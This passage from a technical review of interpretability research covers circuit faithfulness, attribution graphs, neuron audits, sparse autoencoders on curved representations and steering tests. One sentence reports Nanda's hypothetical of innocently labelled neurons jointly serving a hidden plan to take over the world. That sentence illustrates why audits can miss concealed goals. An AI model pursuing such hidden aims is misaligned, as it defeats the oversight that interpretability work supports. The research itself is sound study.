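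The agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on choices unrelated to the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to how the ablation is done. Researchers can ablate whole heads or single edges, at every token or only at some, and can replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on another prompt. The choice partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. The corrupted prompts of Wang and colleagues also end in "gave a drink to", so average outputs on them still contain the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to choose the right one. If every outside head were set to zero, the circuit would also have to account for why the model predicts a name at all.

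Averaging across prompts before comparing a circuit with the full model can also hide the circuit's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has logit differences of 1 and 7 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 4. The circuit's average is 3.5 and the model's is 4, so the circuit appears to recover 87.5 percent of the model's logit difference. On the individual prompts, it recovers 300 percent and 57 percent. The average looks close because the circuit's value is too high on the first prompt and too low on the second.

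One can answer Miller and colleagues by specifying the ablation as part of the claim. It is still substantive to say that these heads determine which of the names GPT-2 Small predicts, given that a name comes next. But a score of 87 percent can't be compared with a score from another study unless both used the same procedure.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which is that the same behaviour can have many valid explanations. They trained very small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for circuits that reproduce the networks' behaviour. In a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be validly interpreted as more than 500 different combinations of logic gates. When they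 instead started from an algorithm and searched the network for places that matched it, they again found many.

A perfect score therefore can't show that a circuit is the only one, even in a network small enough to search completely. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, and suggest that it might be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This seems right for many practical purposes, but it helps less with the dispute between features and manifolds, which is about which of two adequate descriptions the network's computation follows. Non-uniqueness doesn't favour geometry either, because Méloux and colleagues also found that one algorithm can match several different subspaces of the same network.

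### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large parts, and a single head may do different things on different prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer method, developed at Anthropic, that traces the model's computation on one prompt at a time and uses dictionary features as the parts.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the computation of the MLP layers instead of reconstructing the activations it reads. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

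For a given prompt, the transcoder then takes the place of the MLPs, and the researchers make two corrections. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, so that the substitute model gives exactly the original output on this prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. With those fixed, everything between one dictionary feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants, so the influence of feature s on feature t is simply

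(activation of s) × (weight of the path from s to t)

An attribution graph shows these influences as edges. The edges into a feature, including those from error terms and constants, add up to its total input. Since a full graph is far too large to read, the researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the output "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the Texas features with California ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes another of their examples, in which the model had to continue a couplet after a line ending in "grab it" and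 ended its own line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the break between the lines, although the Anthropic team had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end. The method can therefore do more than confirm researchers' guesses. Plotting shapes would probably not have led to the same finding, because researchers would first have had to guess which words to plot.

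The graphs leave out a lot. Without its error terms, the substitute is a much poorer model. The best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token only about half the time. The error terms restore the right output on each prompt but don't show how the model computes the missing part. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did, which was a large part of the explanation in the indirect-object circuit. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

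The nodes also have whatever faults the dictionary has. If the dictionary tiles a curve that represents a quantity, the graph will show a separate node for each stretch of the curve, as happened with line breaking and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The swap from Texas to California is strong evidence that those dictionary features matter, but states naturally suit separate features, because nothing lies halfway between Texas and California in the way that midnight lies between two days.

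### Sparse weights and pieces of weights

Researchers can avoid the substitute model by training a network that is easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task in Python code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

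In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Researchers can trace this circuit from weight to weight, so it passes the weights test more fully than either the indirect-object circuit or an attribution graph.

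Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and they struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks also involve choosing between a few options. Forcing a network to use few connections might discourage circles and other arrangements that spread a quantity over many neurons.

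Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models and divides up the weights that the model already has. A list on Goodfire's website includes *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025), in which Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. For every input, a small additional network estimates each piece's importance from 0 to 1. Training then shrinks the pieces by random amounts and requires the model's output to stay the same. An important piece hardly shrinks, while an unimportant one may shrink to nothing. A further penalty pushes down the number of pieces rated important. A piece therefore counts as unused on an input only if the model can do without it, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find a direction in the activations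 that no later layer uses. Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) extends this approach to language models.

Although the method looks discrete, it might split a geometric operation into arbitrary pieces. A rotation of the weekday circle acts on a plane, so it takes two pieces, and both would be important for nearly every day. Any two directions at right angles in the plane would give an equally exact pair. If a decomposition found two pieces that were almost always important together, and different training runs divided the same plane differently, this would suggest that the natural unit is the plane rather than the individual pieces.

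### Ninety percent of neuron poles

If single neurons were understandable, circuits could use them as nodes, and nobody would need to train a dictionary first. Arora and colleagues built a tracing method that does use neurons, with gradients to attribute a model's output to its MLP neurons. How much the resulting graph explains depends on whether people can tell what each neuron does. Bricken and colleagues thought they mostly couldn't, since the median neuron in their small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

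Nick Cammarata disagrees in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In older networks that set negative numbers to zero, a neuron can only be on or off. The neurons in many current language models compute a product instead:

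activation = gate(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the incoming residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and the gate stays close to zero unless g·x is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. The two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions, and the audit counts them separately.

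Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image model. *Zoom In* had presented one of its neurons, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, as a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata now reads it as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new reading is a real improvement because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

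Cammarata calls the wider pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, and from there to something more distant. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it arbitrary. The newsletter thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to some Base64-encoded web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When decoded, the web addresses contained "pr" words.

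A finding by Cammarata challenges superposition as an account of neurons. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a network that runs short of space packs unrelated features together. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller versions instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. The two results may be compatible, because the toy model's features were independent, unlike those of real images.

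Superposition may still occur. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition and polysemantic neurons can each occur without the other. A network could store its features in orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons, and every neuron would then respond to several features even though none were in superposition. Conversely, the residual stream can hold features in superposition even if each MLP neuron that writes to it responds to a single feature.

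### Why 90 percent is not comparable with 1.7 percent

In 2023 Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that found about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. thezvi notes that this figure is not directly comparable with the new figure of 90 percent. The two audits differ in model, unit and standard.

The difference in standards probably matters most. In 2023 a language model described each neuron, a model then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token, and the neuron counted only if the predictions matched closely. A description could therefore get the main theme right and still fail. The new audit tests whether a pole has one main job, and Cammarata acknowledges that the answer depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one accepts as "one thing".

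Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that detects one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two clean poles. If 90 percent of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have two clean poles, and many of those detect two different things.

Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with current tools. Hindustan Times reports that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, and the model is the same as in 2023, so this is a much fairer comparison. But the tools improved and the standard became looser, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

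Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The worry is that a clever enough observer can find a theme in almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* shows how easily this can happen, although it argues in support of Cammarata. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all of which turn out to come from Italy. The shared origin could explain the neuron's responses or be a coincidence that the observer noticed. To tell which, one would have to predict how the neuron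 responds to things not on the list, such as Italian cheese and German shotguns.

Nanda's second objection is that understanding some of what a neuron does is easier than guaranteeing that one has understood all of it. A neuron with an innocent label may do something else in combination with others. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Even a good audit of individual neurons can't rule this out, because showing what a combination does requires studying the circuit.

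### The companion paper and outside checks

The promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Its main claim is that most neurons have a single causal role or one that far outweighs the others. The paper allows that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

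They also test their descriptions by prediction, which partly answers the complaint about loose standards. Given a neuron's description, a second language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for the real ones repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The researchers' agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

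When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They argue that a neuron has most of its effect when it is strongly active, which is also when a description fits it best.

That figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by inneratom-ai (2026), repeats the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model needs on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9 percent limit. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8 percent of neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models are not mixtures of experts, the share was 37.9 percent for the smallest model and 21.5 percent for the largest. The share falls with size, as Cammarata's optimism would suggest, but the number of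 neurons rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A complete explanation of a single prediction would therefore have to cover more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron were easy to understand. The post does not test whether each neuron has only one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closer to testing that claim by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

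This supports Cammarata's suggestion that a neuron's effect may be more uniform than its inputs, but it is a weaker claim than his because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them are related to the fact. In Part 2 of the study, they chose neurons based on their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

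By the end of November 2026, there was good evidence that many neurons are easier to describe than researchers had believed in 2023, but nobody outside Goodfire had reproduced the 90 percent figure.

### One job per neuron and a curve across neurons

Goodfire published both Cammarata's essay and the series of articles that calls geometry the missing half of an explanation of neural networks. The two positions don't have to conflict, because finding a clear role for each neuron doesn't rule out a manifold that the neurons form together. Tigges and colleagues treat them partly as rivals, saying that their study could have shown neurons to be the wrong unit, for instance if the meaningful units had turned out to be clusters of neurons or manifolds in activation space.

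Suppose that seven neurons each have a preferred day of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, and that each one computes

ReLU(cos(angle between the current time and the preferred day) − 0.5)

A discrete description and a continuous one can both be true of the same seven neurons, one for each day of the week. At the exact position of Monday, the Monday neuron has an activation of 0.50, the Sunday and Tuesday neurons have 0.12, and the other four have zero. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the neurons for those two days both have 0.40 and the rest have zero. An auditor who looked at strong activations would correctly conclude that each neuron has one function. Together, the seven activations also trace a closed curve as the week passes. If a later layer adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by its neuron's activation, the direction of the sum gives the time of the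 week to within about four hours.

The networks that learned modular addition are a real example of this. Most of their neurons respond to a single frequency, which could be described as a single role, but the computation only makes sense as an operation on a circle that many neurons represent together.

The part of the model being studied also matters, because the residual stream lacks the natural axes that neurons give the MLP layers. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable. He favours parameter decomposition for attention and methods that find multidimensional subspaces in the residual stream. On this view, Goodfire's two lines of work mostly describe different parts of the model.

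They could still conflict over weak activations. In the example of the seven neurons, the Monday neuron is the strongest throughout Monday, and only the balance between it and its neighbours shows whether the time is early or late in the day. If one kept only the strongest neuron, the sum would jump from one day to the next and could be wrong by up to half a day. A 2.9 percent rise in average prediction error could easily hide this kind of loss, since few predictions depend on whether it is early or late Monday. One could check by silencing a model's weak activations and testing it on questions about times between two days. If the model answered them as well as before, it would be making little use of the curve at those points.

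## Tests of sparse autoencoders on curved representations

When a sparse autoencoder divides a curve into pieces, the division may come from the autoencoder's own training objective rather than from the network under study. Researchers can check this by analyzing the objective for a simple shape and by training autoencoders on data with a known shape.

### What the objective does to a circle

A sparse autoencoder computes each strength f as ReLU(w·x + c), which is never negative. If x̂ is its reconstruction of the activation x, and every direction has length 1, training in the standard version minimises

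‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ controls how strongly the second term penalizes activity. Two common variants change the second term. JumpReLU autoencoders penalize the number of active directions, while TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest strengths for each input and set the rest to zero.

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has four directions pointing up, down, left and right. The point at the top needs only the "up" direction, at strength 1. A point halfway between the top and the right needs two directions at strength 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. Points close to a direction are cheaper, and every added direction brings more points close to one. With n evenly spaced directions, exact reconstruction takes an average total strength of

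tan(π/n) / (π/n)

which approaches 1 as n grows. The table also gives the average error if only one direction may be active at a time.

| Directions | Average total strength, exact reconstruction | Average squared error, one active direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

A larger dictionary can thus always lower the loss by dividing the circle into more pieces, although the gains soon become small. The circle is the same in all three rows, so the number of pieces reflects the dictionary.

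These figures assume ideal strengths, which a real encoder can only approximate. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 directions on such a circle. Each direction became active on its own arc, and adding directions kept lowering the loss slightly until the dictionary had dozens of them.

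### Common curves and rare features

A real dictionary has to cover many features at once, so each extra tile on one curve uses a direction that could have represented another feature. Suppose a curve is present in one token in ten, and one more tile would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average reduction is then 0.0001 per token. Using the direction for a new feature might reduce the loss by almost 1 whenever that feature occurs, but if it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the average reduction is only about 0.00001. The extra tile therefore lowers the average loss more, even though it adds nothing that researchers want to know.

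Michaud and colleagues turned this trade-off into a scaling law. They assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n tiles is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that a dictionary discovers grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

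With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million directions found just 3 million features.

The same paper gives good reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension of the feature's subspace, which for a circle means the four directions in the first row of the table. Real features probably vary in intensity too, as the cone-shaped weekday activations that Engels and colleagues found suggest.

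The form of the encoder is a plausible explanation. A direction that covers 20 degrees on either side of its centre at radius 1 needs a threshold of 0.94. With that threshold, it is never active at radius 0.5 and covers 62 degrees on either side at radius 2. A direction with the right width at one radius therefore has the wrong width at another. A TopK encoder mainly compares activation strengths with each other, so it should be less affected, but Michaud and colleagues ran this test only with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

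Michaud and colleagues also looked for fine tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Few directions had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the autoencoder they inspected, those neighbours were never active. This rules out only very fine tiling, since neighbouring directions on a circle with 24 tiles have a similarity of just under 0.97. They leave open whether manifolds distort how real autoencoders scale.

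### Splitting without a curve

Dictionaries also split features unrelated to curves. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger one, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If dictionaries converged on a fixed list of features as they grew, one could treat that list as the network's true parts.

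In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders don't converge on a canonical list of units, which would have to be unique, complete and made of indivisible units. To test completeness, they inserted directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A direction that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 directions for GPT-2 Small, 657 directions in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

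Leask and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder's directions can be divided further by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as a data point. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and several others, including words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55 percent of the variance, so many directions may be only partly composite.

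The sparsity penalty explains why a large dictionary combines features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six directions needs two of them for a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary with nine directions can have one for every combination and use only one at a time, which is sparser. The network represents nothing continuous and doesn't change with the dictionary, so finding more features with a larger dictionary isn't evidence that a network represents a curve or has more parts. Larger dictionaries also don't necessarily keep producing finer tilings. Dictionaries of different sizes tiled the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku in much the same way.

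### Each encoder assumes a geometry

Encoder type matters as well as dictionary size. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type limits the regions of activation space in which a direction can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a direction can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. With TopK, the regions depend mostly on angle. Because k is the same for every input, TopK also assumes that all concepts need the same number of directions.

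The test of the first assumption used clusters of points in a plane, some of which lay too close to the centre for a straight line to separate them from the rest. Each direction was scored by F1, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the direction picks out every point in a cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU directions scored 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but never more than 0.5 for one that a line could not.

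The second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders used more directions where needed. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that switching encoders can reveal some concepts and hide others. The boundaries between weekday features in a plot therefore depend partly on which boundaries the encoder can produce.

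### Known shapes in superposition

In a language model, many features contribute to each activation, so neither a lone circle nor a set of separate clusters resembles one closely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built a test that includes superposition. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, such as circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each of the 48 versions in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 directions on two million of these sums, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

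The autoencoders represented the shapes in different ways depending on k:

- **Shattering** occurred when k was low. Separate directions covered separate stretches of a shape, and many directions also served unrelated shapes.
- **Compact capture** occurred in a narrow range above that. A small, fixed group of directions spanned the flat space around the shape, and the same group was active at every point.
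- **Dilution** occurred when k was high. Several overlapping directions were active at each point, and the active group changed gradually along the shape, so the shape used far more directions than its embedding dimension requires.

Compact capture would be the most useful result for a researcher, because the strengths of a few features would serve as coordinates for the whole shape. To test whether it happens in a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, most with 32,768 or 65,536 features. They tested the autoencoders on activations for quantities such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. For each quantity, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the shape the features rebuilt. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the shape's embedding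 dimension, as expected from dilution.

Most individual features still covered one stretch of the shape, and their strength rose and fell smoothly along it. For the years, most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, and the digit features became active every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues classify the curve of years as a helix, so the digit features might correspond to its turns. If so, the features show a regularity that one could easily miss in a two-dimensional plot.

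Bhalla and colleagues also compared features across autoencoders. The features' directions matched only weakly, but the way their strengths varied along a particular manifold matched strongly. This makes sense for a circle, because rotating a ring of eight tiles by any angle doesn't change the loss.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that geometry explains several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including their instability and confusing labels. It probably explains them in part. But combinations of concepts such as "blue square" can cause similar problems without a manifold, so an unstable dictionary alone is not evidence of curved geometry.

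### Putting the pieces back together

If the pieces of a manifold are spread over a dictionary of 32,768 directions, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Grouping directions that point the same way can separate pieces on opposite sides of a circle, because those pieces point in opposite directions. Grouping features that are often active together can combine features that merely share a topic.

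Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each feature as s = 1 if it is active and s = −1 if not, and gives every pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The number Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two features once all the others are taken into account. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Compact capture produces positive links, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution a mixture. The method groups features with strong links of either sign, then checks whether each group's activity has only a few main dimensions.

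In a test on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising links clearly separated the groups. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. The test was small, and similarity can still be useful, since Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday circle. Applied to a whole dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the Ising method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. These four examples show that the method can work, but not how often. Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround because features that respond to several things at once blur the links.

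### Reading the labels one at a time

Someone who reads a dictionary's features one at a time may miss the curve they form together. Goodfire's slant-rhyme curve runs from perfect rhymes with "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor ones such as "wire". Of the 23 features on this curve, 17 have labels that mention words or strings containing "or", including "Horde", "Port", "morph" and "Corporate", although Goodfire presents the features as apparently unrelated fragments. The other six labels include ones about triangles, human evolution and the boundaries between web-page tags. Another of the six, for names beginning with "Marg", may belong near "car".

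The full list is therefore more informative than Goodfire suggests, and most readers would soon notice the repeated letters. They would be less likely to learn that the curve orders words by the sound of their endings, because many labels describe how words begin. The labels are more informative for Llama's temperature manifold. Goodfire gives the labels for two features at opposite ends of it, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", and a reader who saw both would immediately guess that the quantity is temperature.

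### Dictionaries of points and blocks

Some newer methods replace single directions with units better suited to curved or multidimensional features. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which learns reference points and represents each activation by how close it is to them. The strengths assigned to the points add up to 1, and the number of active points can vary. SpaDE scored a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster in their plane. On activations from the image model DINOv2, it had the most specific units for all ten classes of photograph, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

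SpaDE handles superposition poorly. In most of these tests, each data point belonged to only one concept. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, reference points near the data represent pairs such as "Monday in March", and covering every pair takes 7 × 12 = 84 of them, whereas separate directions for days and months would number only 19. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the reference points cannot lie close to either of the original shapes. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62 percent of the variance, while the conventional autoencoders explained at least 84 percent.

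*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) still sums directions, but groups them into small blocks and encourages few active blocks instead of few active directions. This removes the incentive to tile. Suppose the penalty on a block is the Euclidean norm of its strengths, which may be negative, and one block spans the plane of a circle. The penalty is then √(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 at every angle, a value that an ordinary dictionary approaches only with very many tiles.

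On image models, three versions of the method described activations more briefly than dictionaries of single directions did, so the method passes the economy test, at least for activations. The concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. One block represented faces, with eyes and noses in different regions. However, a feature that needs only one direction wastes the rest of its block, and someone still has to find the curve inside each block. The evidence also comes from image models, so it is not yet clear how well blocks suit language models.

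### Distortion and approximation

The best argument for ordinary sparse autoencoders is that they don't require researchers to know what to look for. Probes and SMDS can find the shape of a quantity, such as the date, only if the data is labelled with it. An autoencoder needs only activations, and can sort hundreds of millions of tokens into tens of thousands of features. The weekday circle, often cited against one-dimensional features, was first found as a cluster of dictionary features in GPT-2. The manifold for scientific uncertainty was also found with a dictionary, and Gurnee and colleagues made little progress on line breaking until they used one.

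The case against sparse autoencoders is strongest when someone treats their features as the network's parts. The number of features that cover a curved representation depends on the size of the dictionary, the boundaries between them depend partly on the encoder, and their labels can hide the order that connects them. Good labels don't show that the features are parts of the network, since autoencoders trained on random networks can produce features whose labels score about as well.

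Tiling therefore distorts how many units there are and where one ends and the next begins, but it can approximate an activation's position on a curve very accurately. In the circle example, eight tiles reduce the error to 5 percent with only one active at a time. Researchers can recover much of the shape by grouping the tiles, but they have to know that grouping is necessary.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the network uses the shape, because the training objective includes the activation x but not the model's output. For the same reason, an autoencoder can blur a small ripple that later layers depend on with hardly any change in the reconstruction error.

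## Interventions: does moving along the shape change behaviour?

Interventions bring the model's output into the test. For a curve, the steering test usually has four steps.

1. Find a subspace in which the activations vary with the quantity, for example with principal component analysis.
2. Average the activations for each value of the quantity to get one point per value, called a centroid, and fit a smooth curve through the centroids.
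3. Replace a prompt's activation within the subspace by a point on the curve, and repeat this for a series of points leading from one value to another.
4. Compare the outputs with those from a straight line between the same endpoints, and with those from a change of equal size in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

The straight-line control tests whether the curve's bend matters, and the random-subspace control tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

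### The midpoint between Monday and Thursday

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero. Thursday is three sevenths of a turn away, at about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(3π/7) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, while the midpoint of the arc is 1 from the centre.

Both midpoints have the same angle, 77 degrees, which is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The effect of the straight line therefore depends on how later layers read the plane. Suppose each day's score is ten times the dot product of the activation with that day's point, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the midpoint of the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday each get almost 50 percent. At the midpoint of the straight line, they each get 40 percent, and Monday and Thursday each get 9 percent. The output is less certain along the straight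 line, but it still passes through the days in order.

If each day instead has its own direction at right angles to the others, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is half of each, with no Tuesday or Wednesday component, and the output jumps from Monday to Thursday. A curve that winds through many dimensions can cause the same jump. So if straight-line steering skips the days in between, this is evidence against a flat circle read in this simple way, but it doesn't distinguish a winding curve from a list of separate directions.

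### Swapping one day or month for another

Engels and colleagues tested the circles that represent the starting day or month in prompts such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answers 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answers 143. The researchers kept the five largest principal components of the activations and fitted a linear map from these to an ideal circle. They then swapped in the position of a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. They calculated the new position from the formula for the circle instead of copying it from another prompt's activation, so it carried no other information about the new day or month.

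This gave 294 swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months. The researchers measured the logit difference between the original answer and the correct answer for the inserted day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the weekday average was −2.58, which corresponds to the new answer being about 13 times as probable as the old one. In the early layers, both weekday and month swaps worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

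They also tried the plane they found by clustering a sparse autoencoder's features. The logit difference at layer 8 was slightly weaker, at −2.01, but this plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, it still gave a logit difference of −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The discrete method apparently found the more stable version of the plane.

Engels and colleagues compared the circle with the five principal components, the whole activation and the average activation. They did not compare it with a random plane, but that would have been a weak baseline. Another plane within the same five components would be a stronger control.

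### Steering along a fitted curve

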